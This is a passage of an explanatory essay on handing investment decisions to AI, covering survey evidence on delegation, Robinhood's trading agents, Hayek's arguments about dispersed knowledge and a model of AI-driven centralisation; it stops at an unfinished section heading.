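# Delegating capital allocation to AI and the loss of dispersed human judgment

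## How much of the choice of where capital goes has been handed to AI?

Capital allocation means deciding which firms, projects or people receive investment, credit or grants. In a market economy, loan officers, fund managers, company boards and households with spare money share this work, and each knows some things the others don't. Many now give part of it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to models from a handful of companies. Since Friedrich Hayek's writing in the 1940s, economists have debated what a society loses when a few people decide in place of many. Whether that argument applies to AI depends first on how much of the decision-making people have handed over.

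A town bakery that wants $80,000 for a second oven competes for the same savings as a chip maker that wants $8 billion for a factory. If a household in the town puts $10,000 in the bank, the bank can lend it to the bakery or buy the chip maker's bonds. The loan officer will read the bakery's accounts, but she may also know the baker, and know that a school is about to open across the road. The bank will charge the baker at least the interest rate it could earn on the bonds.

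The household might prefer a fund. A manager who picks stocks will compare the chip maker with its rivals, while an index fund buys every security in a published list at set weights without judging any of them. The household can also buy the chip maker's shares directly. Most such purchases pay another investor, so the company receives none of the money. But buying pushes the share price up, and at a higher price the company gives up a smaller stake for each dollar it raises later.

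Traders have used computers in these markets for decades. In algorithmic trading, a program sets the timing, price and size of orders, usually by rules that its owners wrote. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. It can read the chip maker's annual report and produce an opinion without following rules that someone wrote beforehand. An AI agent also takes actions, such as placing trades.

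### Four degrees of delegation

An investor can hand over the chip-maker decision to AI to different degrees. At the lowest level, AI summarises the annual report in a page and the investor does the rest. At the next, AI also recommends an action, such as "buy". At the third, AI acts with approval, preparing the order for a person to confirm. At the highest, AI acts alone within limits that someone set in advance.

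As of late 2026, AI does a good deal of summarising, a fair amount of recommending and very little acting. This scale records who takes the final action, which is not always who made the judgment. Someone who approves forty orders without reading them has delegated more than someone who asks for a recommendation and argues with it. Even a summary involves a choice about what matters in the report, and if ten thousand investors read the same summary, that choice has been made once for all of them.

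The American brokerage app Robinhood is the clearest case of the move toward acting. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system, at first only to trade shares. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money in it. The company promised previews of orders "when appropriate" and warned in its disclosures that an agent might place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. It also disclaimed any duty to supervise or audit these agents. In one of its suggested uses, which fits the example above, a customer with a hunch about semiconductors has an agent choose the stocks, watch for new entrants and analyst upgrades, and rebalance at intervals.

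Four months later the company moved the agents inside its own app, so customers no longer needed technical skill to use them. In its statement of September 29, Robinhood (2026) said that customers approve each trade by default, but can switch this setting off at any time and let the agent trade without approval. At the end of October Robinhood still advertised approvals by default, and still listed as "coming soon" the feature that would let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

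Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the company's customer base at roughly 29 million. Over 150,000 customers, about one in two hundred, had opened an agent account by late September. Roberts also wrote that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but the company's own wording is that agents *use its tools* that often. That is about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for price lookups but hardly for trades. The company published the number of accounts but not the amount of money in them, which would be the more useful figure.

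Most asset managers use AI, but few let it make investment decisions. *Most asset managers are using AI* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports on a survey of 131 asset managers worldwide by the consultancy Mercer in early 2026. It found that 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy and another 27% were running pilots. Only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on recommendations or trades. They used it mostly early in the process, to generate ideas, read unstructured data and look for signals, and much less to build portfolios. Their reasons for holding back were largely practical, with 69% citing data quality or access and 59% citing regulation. Forecasts need to allow for these obstacles going away. *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, by the law firm Cooley, summarises a separate survey of American institutional investors,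 in which 68% reported extensive or moderate use in research and decision-making. This is compatible with Mercer's findings, because a firm can use AI heavily in research without letting it trade.

### What the surveys of ordinary investors measure

The claim that three out of four investors use AI circulated in October 2026. It came from SoFi, which sells investment accounts, and reached the public through an article written for the company, WFTV's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026). SoFi surveyed 1,000 American adults, and 75% of the investors among them said they turned to AI for investing-related questions, which could include looking up a term as well as choosing a stock. SoFi also reported that 86% of these users had made an investing decision based on what AI told them. Together, these figures imply that nearly two-thirds of investors have acted on AI output.

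SoFi's figure of 65% is very hard to reconcile with other surveys. In June 2026, YouGov asked 854 Americans who manage their own investments where they learn about products and strategies, and 14% named AI tools. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (March 2026) reported that 5% of adults had made a specific investment on the basis of AI. Comparing this with SoFi's figure requires the share of adults who invest. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) found in *Investors in the United States* that 34% of adults held investments outside retirement accounts in 2024. Even if all of Verasight's 5% belonged to that group, they would make up only about 15% of it. The comparison is rough because it combines two surveys from different years, but no reasonable adjustment would raise 15% to 65%.

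Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* and found that 47% had used generative AI for financial information or investment decisions, though 41% of those users did so rarely. They recruited about half the sample from an online survey platform and the rest from Public, a brokerage app with its own AI assistant, and they caution that these people may be more skilled with technology than most investors. The 47% figure is therefore best read as describing early adopters.

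The most useful survey for present purposes is British, because it asked about degrees of delegation and not just about "use". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned an online survey of 5,026 adults in April 2026. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% currently used AI for some personal finance task. The category is wide and includes budgeting and tax returns. Among these users:

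- 72% had AI summarise, explain or simplify information;
- 61% had it suggest what to do;
- 24% uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements;
- 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

The last group is about 2% of adults, and access alone does not give permission to move money. An American poll gives a similar overall level. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,075 adults, but the 20% is a share of those who had sought financial advice in the past year. About three-quarters of Americans had done so, according to *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp), so the share of all adults is nearer 15%.

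The FCA's researchers also described hypothetical services to people and asked whether they would use them. For saving and investing, 34% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that recommends, 28% one that acts with permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone on goals set in advance. People's answers about products they have never used are weak evidence of what they will do. Still, the drop from the least to the most autonomous service is smaller than one might expect, and far more people said they would use the most autonomous one than now use anything similar.

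In an FCA survey of people who had used AI to shop for financial products, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, had compared its advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% had followed its suggestion. This is somewhat reassuring, but attitudes among the young are looser. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a smaller survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking of it, in which 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. Someone who does that is at "recommends" on the scale but has in substance handed over the whole decision.

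### Few owners, few models, few sources

People who worry about concentration in finance can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

One kind of concentration is that few people own the capital. AI does not obviously cause this, and Robinhood markets its agents as giving small investors the tools of hedge funds. A second kind is that few companies supply the models. Roberts described 29 million Robinhood customers choosing between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the cheapest OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which strongly encourages everyone to use the same one. The third kind is that few sources supply the information. Every Robinhood agent starts with the same few dozen market data feeds, and customers can add subscriptions from a menu of eleven companies. Two different models given identical feeds may well reach the same view of the chip maker, and both will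 lack local knowledge, such as the school across from the bakery.

A market can have many investors but few distinct judgments among them. This is called monoculture, and it occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. These investors may agree without ever looking at what others are buying, whereas in herding, people set aside their own information to follow what others do.

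How much delegation reduces the number of separate judgments depends on how much of the decision customers leave to the AI. Robinhood's agent can carry out the instruction "Buy $200 of Ford stock," but the judgment is entirely the customer's, so a million such orders through one model still reflect a million opinions about Ford. If a customer instead asks the agent to look for opportunities overnight, the model has to choose the companies, because the customer has expressed no view about any of them. Counts of agents or trades do not distinguish these cases.

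Investors weren't independent thinkers before AI either. In the 2024 data from Lin and colleagues, 61% of investors under 35 made decisions on the recommendations of social media personalities, and 29% had bought a "meme stock" or another investment trending online. Investors under 35 relied most on friends, family and colleagues (85%), who are at least different people for each investor. AI should be compared with this mix of influences, and it might improve on parts of it.

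### Lost knowledge and sudden selling

Public discussion of AI in markets tends to conflate two harms. The one at issue here is that fewer independent judgments reach prices and lending decisions, so money goes to worse uses than it might have. The other is instability, when many investors sell at once and prices move sharply. Roberts imagined agents that confer and move into or out of an asset together. In the Mercer survey, 24% of managers named system-level risks such as herding among the biggest blind spots in current regulation. Both concerns are mainly about instability.

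The epistemic harm can occur without financial instability. Suppose that every bank in the country scores small loans with one model, and that the model cannot learn about schools that have not opened yet. Some bakeries that would have done well once a school opened nearby don't get loans for their ovens. Loans that were never made leave no repayment records, so the banks will never see the mistake in their own data. Instability can also occur without shared judgment. Investors who disagree about everything will still sell together if they have all borrowed to buy shares and their lenders all want the money back.

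If AI-guided investors sell at the same moment, that is some evidence that their decisions had a common source, though we would first have to rule out other causes, such as news that would have led any sensible person to sell. A quiet market, however, is little evidence that investors are deciding independently. Instability is also harmful in itself. A chip maker that has to issue shares in the week of a sell-off pays more to finance its factory, even if the factory is a sound investment.

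## What did Hayek think dispersed decision-makers know?

Hayek worked out his view of what dispersed decision-makers know during the socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920. The debate was about whether a government that owned all the factories could decide sensibly what to build. Part of the problem was the amount of arithmetic involved, much of which computers have since made manageable, but Hayek was mainly concerned with where the numbers would come from.

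### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a state that owned every factory, mine and machine. People there could still swap consumer goods, so a cigar would still have a price in cigarettes. But nobody would buy or sell machines, so machines would have no price. Planners considering a new railway would know that it would make some transport cheaper and use up labour, iron, coal and machinery, but without prices they could not add up these costs and compare them with the savings. Some Marxists proposed counting everything in hours of labour. Mises replied that this would value two products equally if each took ten hours in all, even if one needed twice as much of a scarce raw material.

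This has little bearing on AI investors. Even if everyone bought shares on a model's advice, markets in machines and land would still exist, and the railway's accountants could still make their calculations.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. Lange (1967) later summarized his scheme in *The Computer and the Market*. The board starts from any set of prices, raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed and decide how much to produce. Lange wanted output at the level where price equals the lowest average cost. Abba Lerner, who was on the same side, argued in *A Note on Socialist Economics* (1936) that price should instead equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. An extra passenger on a half-empty train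 costs almost nothing, so a fare that covers the average cost keeps out people whose trip would be worth more than it costs.

Hayek answered in 1940, in an essay he reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He allowed that trial and error would not be unreasonable if conditions hardly changed. But he argued that in a changing economy the board would always be late, because it could act only after firms had reported and officials had checked the reports. It would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, which makes no sense for ships, buildings and other goods made to order.

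Hayek's best point was that someone has to find the cheapest way to make something, whereas the socialists wrote as if managers could look it up. He thought the person who finds it was often not the one already running the plant. In a market, an outsider with a cheaper method can start a business and undercut everyone else, but under Lange's scheme the outsider has to persuade the planning board first.

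Lange promised a reply for that autumn, but it took him a quarter of a century, according to Kowalik (1987) in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*. Lange then wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had counted 70,699 equations for an economy of 100 people and 700 goods. A computer is a good answer to the objection that there are too many equations to solve, but it does not help if nobody knows what numbers to put in them.

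### A shortage of tin

Hayek's best-known statement of his view, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), argued that economists had been solving the wrong problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the facts, but no mind does. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a ship is leaving half empty, a machine is standing idle, or a warehouse has stock to spare. Economists now call this local knowledge, although Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* points out that Hayek never used the phrase.

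Besides local knowledge, the owner of the idle machine needs to know how badly people elsewhere want what it makes. Hayek thought prices supply this information. His example was tin. He gave no figures, but the example is easier to follow with some.

Suppose a cannery, a foundry and an instrument maker each use one tonne of tin. Switching to another material would cost the cannery an extra $2,000, the foundry $6,000 and the instrument maker $9,000. Each firm knows only its own figure. Then a mine closes, leaving two tonnes for the three of them.

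The instrument maker had been buying from that mine, so it looks for tin elsewhere and offers more. The others have to match the offer or go without. Once tin costs $2,000 more, the cannery finds it cheaper to switch to aluminium, and the price of tin stops rising. The cannery's purchases push up the price of aluminium slightly, and some other aluminium users cut back. The remaining tin goes to the two firms that would find it hardest to replace.

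A planning board would have needed all three figures to reach this result, but in the market the cannery's manager needed only his own figure and the price of tin. He didn't need to know that a mine had closed or that the instrument maker existed. An observer can work out from the price that somebody was able to give up tin for about $2,000, but can't learn the foundry's $6,000 or the instrument maker's $9,000.

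Hayek's tin example has two limits. He accepted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably have found the same answer, so the example doesn't show that the task is beyond any possible machine. He also stressed that users of tin don't need to know why it has become scarce. That is true of a cannery deciding what to buy this month, but someone deciding whether to open a new tin mine does need to know, because the price on the day an existing mine closes might be the same whether the cause is a strike that will end in weeks or an exhausted seam that will never recover.

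### Four claims about knowledge

Hayek made at least four claims about knowledge, though people often cite them as a single argument. Even if a machine proved one of them wrong, the others might still hold.

Hayek's claim that knowledge is dispersed is the easiest of his claims to accept. Dispersion is also, in principle, the easiest problem to overcome, with a machine that collects what each person knows. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think AI can do a good deal of this. The machine would need a channel to every person, which phones and databases largely provide, and honest reports, which are harder to get. If a board asks a cannery how badly it needs tin, the cannery has good reason to exaggerate, but much less reason if it must pay for what it says it needs.

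The claim that some knowledge cannot reach a centre in usable form covers two different problems. In 1945 Hayek was mostly worried about statistics, which officials compile by grouping together things that differ in place and quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences. This is much less of a problem now. A ministry in 1945 might have known how many ovens the country had, whereas a modern database can list each oven with its age and location, and an LLM can read a loan officer's notes about a baker.

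The other problem is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words or data. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they stay upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Hayek made a similar point in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He said that much of what he meant by knowledge is an ability to detect certain conditions, not something a person could recite to a government agency.

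Machine learning could capture some of this knowledge, because it learns more or less from what people do rather than what they say. Given thousands of past loans and their results, a model can find patterns that no loan officer ever put into words. But the relevant cues have to be in the data. If an officer judges applicants partly by how they answer an awkward question, a model that sees only the application form cannot learn to do the same.

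The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, believes that no amount of computing would be enough, because some knowledge comes into being only when a person faces a choice. Few people could say offhand what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, but they find out at an airport when a can is $1.99 and there is a free water fountain nearby. She is right that nobody can read the answer in the customer's mind beforehand, but neither can the airport shop, which uses past sales to estimate what customers will pay. A model could do the same, probably better.

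Her argument is stronger where there are no past sales to learn from. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This tendency does not rule out models producing new ideas, but it matters for start-ups and new products, many of which are unusual by design.

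Hayek's case has weakened most on speed. He described an economy that depends on constant small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver, and he doubted that a central board could keep up. A fast enough network with enough computing power would remove most of this problem. For example, a bank that handles a bakery's card payments can follow the bakery's sales day by day. But there is still a delay between a change and the first record of it. The baker may hear about a new school from a customer months before it appears in any database.

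Hayek's claim that some knowledge does not exist until rivals try things is the hardest to answer. In the 1968 lecture, he remarked that nobody would hold a race if they knew in advance who would win. He saw competition the same way, as a procedure for finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Suppose one bakery starts opening at five in the morning for hospital staff and another bets on selling lunches to the school. Nobody knows which idea will pay until the bakeries try, and no survey, sensor or network can collect that fact beforehand because it does not yet exist.

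A machine could get round this in two ways. It could predict the results of trials that nobody has run, which means predicting how customers and rival bakeries will respond to something new and to each other. Or it could run the trials itself. A single AI lender could in principle back fifty different bakeries and watch what happens, but it would test only the ideas it considered worth a try. In a market with many lenders, an idea that most of them think foolish can still get funded. So the loss from relying on one lender depends on how varied its experiments are, and could be small if the lender backs enough projects that it expects to fail.

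Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts, because that would require knowing all the facts it could have found. He instead compared whole societies that use competition with those that do not, and thought history showed that competition clearly worked better. Comparisons of human and AI investors will have the same problem, because researchers can count the bad loans in each group but not the good ideas that neither group funded.

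### Investing in a future that people disagree about

Most of Hayek's examples in 1945 concern the present, such as a ship that is half empty today, but an investor has to judge the future. Whether the bakery's second oven is worth $80,000 depends on bread sales over perhaps ten years, and two well-informed people can look at the same accounts and disagree.

The four claims apply to investment to different degrees. Knowledge of the school is still dispersed, and a loan officer's sense of the baker's character is still partly tacit. Speed matters less, since a bank can take a week to decide on a loan for an oven and a chip maker can spend a year planning a factory. Discovery matters more, because the investment is itself the trial, as when a baker pays for an oven and then finds out whether the town wants more bread.

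In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind people cannot measure. An insurer can price the risk that the bakery burns down because it has records of thousands of similar buildings, but nobody has records of thousands of towns where this school opened opposite this bakery. In Knight's account, people rely on judgment in such cases, some have more of it than others, and profit is the reward for judging well. Investors can also exercise judgment indirectly, as shareholders do when they choose who will manage the firm.

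More data and better models turn some of Knight's uncertainty into risk. A lender with millions of past loans can estimate fairly reliably the chance that an ordinary borrower will default. This works much less well for an $8 billion chip factory, because there are few comparable cases and the return depends on what rival chip makers build. Those rivals are deciding at the same time, possibly with help from the same model.

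Lange saw that present prices are a poor guide in such cases because investment changes the conditions that produced them. In his late essay on computers, he gave the example of the television industry, which created the demand for television sets. He concluded that governments should take long-term investment out of the market and plan it with "shadow prices", which a computer calculates from a stated goal and a list of constraints. He was right about present prices, but shadow prices can be no better than the forecasts that go into them. Lange did not explain whose forecasts the planners should use when people disagree.

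Hayek had asked about this in 1935, in another of the essays in *Individualism and Economic Order*. If several entrepreneurs ask an authority for capital, each promising a different return, the authority has no objective test of the risks. It can look at their past results, but those do not show whether the risks they took were worth taking. In a market, no single body has to decide. People with money back their own views, and those who are wrong have less to invest next time, so over the years capital moves from people who judged badly to people who judged well. A baker whom one bank turns down can also try others, and needs only one of them to agree to lend.

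Delegation to AI could weaken this process even though investors still own the money. If a group of investors all follow one model, they gain and lose together, so losses no longer shift capital towards the better judges among them. People may also choose investments because they are easy to defend. In 1940 Hayek predicted that managers who answered to a planning board would care more about proving that a decision had been reasonable than about being right. A fund manager who follows a widely respected model is in a similar position. If the investment fails, the manager and everyone else who used the model can say that following it was reasonable.

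### Objections to Hayek

Prices reflect investors' guesses about what others will pay, as well as their knowledge of what assets are worth. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest, and Money*, Keynes (1936) compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. So instead of picking the faces they like best, they try to guess what the others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes also gave the example of an investor who believes that an asset's future income makes it worth 30, and who can buy it now for 25. If the market will value it at 20 in three months and the investor has to sell then, the investor will lose 5, even if the estimate of 30 is sound. Someone who knows what the asset is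 worth may therefore not buy it, and the price then won't reflect what they know.

Hayek's general defence of markets was that critics should compare them with methods people could actually use, not with an all-knowing ideal. That is fair, but it gives no reason to trust the chip maker's share price. A more useful reply is that Keynes's objection applies much more to some purchases than to others. The cannery buys tin to use it, so it doesn't matter to the cannery what other people will think of tin next quarter. An investor who plans to hold a share for twenty years and live on the dividends is in nearly the same position, but one who plans to sell in March has to guess what other investors will think, as in the newspaper competition. AI could make such guesses matter less or more. They would matter less if patient owners had good long-range forecasts. They could matter more if most investors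 consulted the same model, because anyone could then predict average opinion very easily by asking it.

Another objection is that if planning works inside large companies, it might work for a whole economy. A big chip maker, for example, divides billions of dollars among its projects through managers and budgets, with no internal market. Mises had already answered this in 1920, arguing that a department's accounts make sense only because the goods and labour in them have prices on an outside market. Hayek added that everyone accepts the need for planning, and the dispute is over whether one authority should do it for everyone. These are good arguments against planning an entire economy, but they leave open how large a firm can grow before its decisions stop reflecting what its employees know. AI may well raise that limit.

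A model that picks shares relies on prices that other people's research helped to form, just as the company's accountants rely on outside prices. This works well as long as those people keep doing the research, but they may soon stop if the model makes their work unprofitable. This problem is related to the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox.

Hayek defended leaving decisions with people who know the circumstances and bear the consequences of their mistakes. He did not defend every investor's opinion, and because many investors know very little, it is reasonable to question whether prices should reflect their views. He conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, and he expected many plans to fail under competition. People who know the circumstances may decide to follow an expert or an AI model, and that choice is itself a use of judgment, as it is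 when Knight's shareholders choose a manager.

So delegating to AI can be consistent with Hayek's argument, but giving many people the right to decide achieves little unless their own knowledge gets into the decisions. A customer uses her knowledge if she tells her AI agent what she has noticed in twenty years of running restaurants and asks it to invest accordingly, but not if she tells it only to make money.

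## Can AI gather local knowledge and so make central allocation work?

A loan officer who knows that a school will open opposite the bakery can type that into a computer. If people can pass on enough of what they know this way, there is less reason to leave decisions to them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, then at Harvard and OpenAI, built a mathematical model of this idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They concluded that powerful AI would probably centralise a good deal of the economy. Their conclusion applies only if AI becomes "transformative", meaning that it can do all the cognitive work humans can.

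### A head office and two cafés

The chapter starts from Hayek, but its model describes a firm. A headquarters and two local managers run two cafés, which either headquarters or the managers can own. Each party chooses how much to invest in the business. For example, a manager might spend months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can describe that effort well enough to pay for it directly, so she makes the effort only if she expects it to help her when the parties later bargain over the profits.

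Ownership affects what a manager can expect from bargaining, because if it breaks down, a manager who owns her café can carry on alone, while one who doesn't has nothing. The model also assumes that managers can cooperate only through headquarters.

Two numbers describe the technology:

- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together and not just hers. If λ is 1.8, it is worth 80% more.
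- Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value that she keeps if she runs her café without headquarters. If α is 0.2, she keeps a fifth.

The parties divide profits by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. The variable v is what a little more effort by one manager adds when she works with headquarters on her café alone.

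In three of the six orders she arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. Her effort then adds αv if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and her effort adds v if she owns her café, but λv if headquarters owns both cafés and can run them together. In the other two orders she arrives last, and ownership doesn't change what her effort adds.

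So she gains v/6 + αv/2 from extra effort as an owner and λv/6 as an employee, plus an amount that is the same either way. Her gain is larger as an employee if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so under this condition everyone invests more if headquarters owns them. Headquarters should therefore own the cafés if the condition holds (Proposition 1). With α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6.

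Proposition 2 is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Each café now comes with an "information asset", which is what its manager knows, and is worthless without it. Suppose only the manager can hold this asset. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager, it can't use the other café, so the coordination gain disappears and λv falls back to v. Owning the cafés then doesn't benefit headquarters, but it takes away the managers' fallback. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

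They think AI will make most of this knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now see this in its sales data. Once the knowledge can move with the café, Proposition 1 applies again, and whether centralisation is better still depends on λ and α.

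### A chain of 100 cafés

Headquarters also needs time to use what it receives. In Proposition 3 there are N similar managers, and headquarters can process only K of their cafés. Central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, λ = 1.8 and α = 0.2, the expression in brackets is about 1.204. If headquarters can process only 50 cafés (K = 50), N/K is 2, so λ would have to exceed about 2.41, and the condition fails. If it can process all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.20, and the condition holds. Processing 67 cafés would be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K greatly, because a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up relevant facts in a far larger store.

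Although the condition fails at 50 cafés, headquarters might still be the better owner if its own investment is valuable enough compared with the managers'. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better, so its failure does not prove that the managers should own the cafés.

The example's equations also assume, rather harshly, that when headquarters owns a café it can't process, the café manager's effort adds nothing in their two-sided bargain. A more natural assumption is that the café loses only the coordination gain and keeps its ordinary value, as a café in a real chain would if nobody at head office was watching it. Under that assumption, the condition becomes λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), which is much easier to meet when K is small.

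| Cafés headquarters can process | λ must exceed (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig) | λ must exceed (unprocessed cafés keep their ordinary value) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.82 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With this change, a λ of 1.8 is enough at 50 cafés. Limited processing capacity may therefore have been less of an obstacle to centralisation than the model implies. If so, AI changes less by removing that limit.

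For capital allocation, the size of λ matters more. A chip factory and the power station that will supply it are worth much more if somebody plans them together. A bakery in one town and a hairdresser in another have almost nothing to coordinate, so λ for a bank that lends to both is close to 1. The condition then fails unless α is tiny, even if the bank can process every loan. The case for central lending must therefore rest on something else, most likely that a lending model is expensive to build and cheap to reuse. That would make headquarters' own investment very valuable, which is the exception the condition allows.

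### Evidence from shops

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts, to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the system had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock.

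These are good examples of decisions moving to the centre once local information could be sent there. But the information was largely sales figures and customer traffic, which are among the easiest kinds of local knowledge to record. At Walmart, people also still made the decisions.

Across American retail, large firms have taken over from small ones. The four biggest retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Nearly all of this happened before LLMs existed. The figures also measure the size of firms, not who makes the decisions inside them. A large bank can let its branches decide whom to lend to, and a franchise with a thousand owners can require them all to follow one manual.

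Research on information technology comes closer to the question. One study found that large software investments came before gains in market share, which partly answers the worry that big firms just buy more software. The only case with a modern LLM is Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model run a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop didn't make a profit, but even a profit would have been little evidence about centralisation, because a single shop has no branches.

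Very little of the evidence concerns investment. Concentration has risen in banking, and private equity firms have been buying small businesses such as opticians and car washes and merging them. Such "add-on" purchases grew from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. This moves investment decisions from many owners to a few, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer no evidence that AI caused it or that the new owners choose better. They acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

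### Knowledge can also flow outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the manual already covers many local decisions, while headquarters has the hard-to-describe skills in marketing and supply chains. If AI can transfer those skills, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain.

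In the model, this means a higher α. In the 100-café example, if headquarters can process everything, the condition fails only when α rises from 0.2 to above 0.78, which is a large but not absurd change. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.

He also mentions online platforms such as Shopify, which provide small sellers with payments, logistics and data analysis but leave business decisions to them. This is a problem for the assumption that managers can coordinate only through a headquarters that owns their assets. If a platform can supply most of the coordination, a large λ may not be a reason for central ownership.

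Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow out from the centre, but think the centre will keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, they answered "Maybe" to the suggestion that AI could help the periphery as much as the centre, and added that single AI agents were outperforming complicated groups of agents. Those results are about how best to arrange software for a task, so they are weak evidence about who should own businesses.

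Goldfarb expects access to AI to spread widely, as it did with personal computers and the internet. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. But wide access doesn't prevent monoculture if a thousand restaurant owners all ask the same model where to open next. Goldfarb's case is much stronger if several good models compete, as he recognises, and if their answers differ.

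The economist Daron Acemoglu had already raised this problem in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He thought it was easy to imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model, and that markets might then stop using dispersed knowledge. He named Alphabet and Microsoft as the leading companies, which is now dated, but his concern applies whichever companies lead. He suggested that people who agree with Hayek about decentralisation may now need regulation to achieve it.

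Acemoglu also doubted that AI could make central planning work. He cited Hayek's remark that local knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and inferred that even a very powerful LLM could not handle it. This is his weaker argument, since LLMs can process much more than statistics.

Acemoglu's argument about power is better. He wrote that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved. A central lender that knows everything about the baker might similarly use its knowledge to charge her the highest interest rate she can afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model excludes this kind of extraction because the parties choose the owner together and then bargain freely. Their paper discusses political power at length, but outside the model.

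### Exceptions, and who keeps learning

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several kinds of decision that might stay local:

- AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, or where someone has to read a face or a tone of voice.
- Signals take time to travel, so a trading program may need to sit next to the exchange, and a Mars rover has to act without waiting for Earth.
- Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing can prevent centralisation even where it would be efficient.
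- People may simply want a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal.

They expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy. In their slides, they dismissed the objection about rare cases and physical skills, saying it "fights the premise of the workshop". That is a fair reply at a workshop on transformative AI, but it means they assume much of what a sceptic would dispute. Rare cases, such as start-ups, also matter more in investment than in retailing. They add that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, which is when investors most need good judgment.

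Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry that centralisation will give people less reason to develop their own skills, but in the model managers invest more under central ownership whenever λ > 1 + 3α. In the model, a manager's investment counts only in groups that include her, so headquarters can't benefit from what she has learned once she leaves. If an AI system recorded everything she learned, headquarters could keep the knowledge and replace her. She would then have much less reason to spend months getting to know the neighbourhood, so there might be less local knowledge for the AI to collect.

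*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* sets out a related model in which people who work to understand their own situation also add a little to what everyone knows, and advice from AI agents replaces some of that work. If loan officers stop visiting businesses because the AI's recommendations are good enough, they will write fewer notes for the next AI to use.

### Facts that nobody has yet

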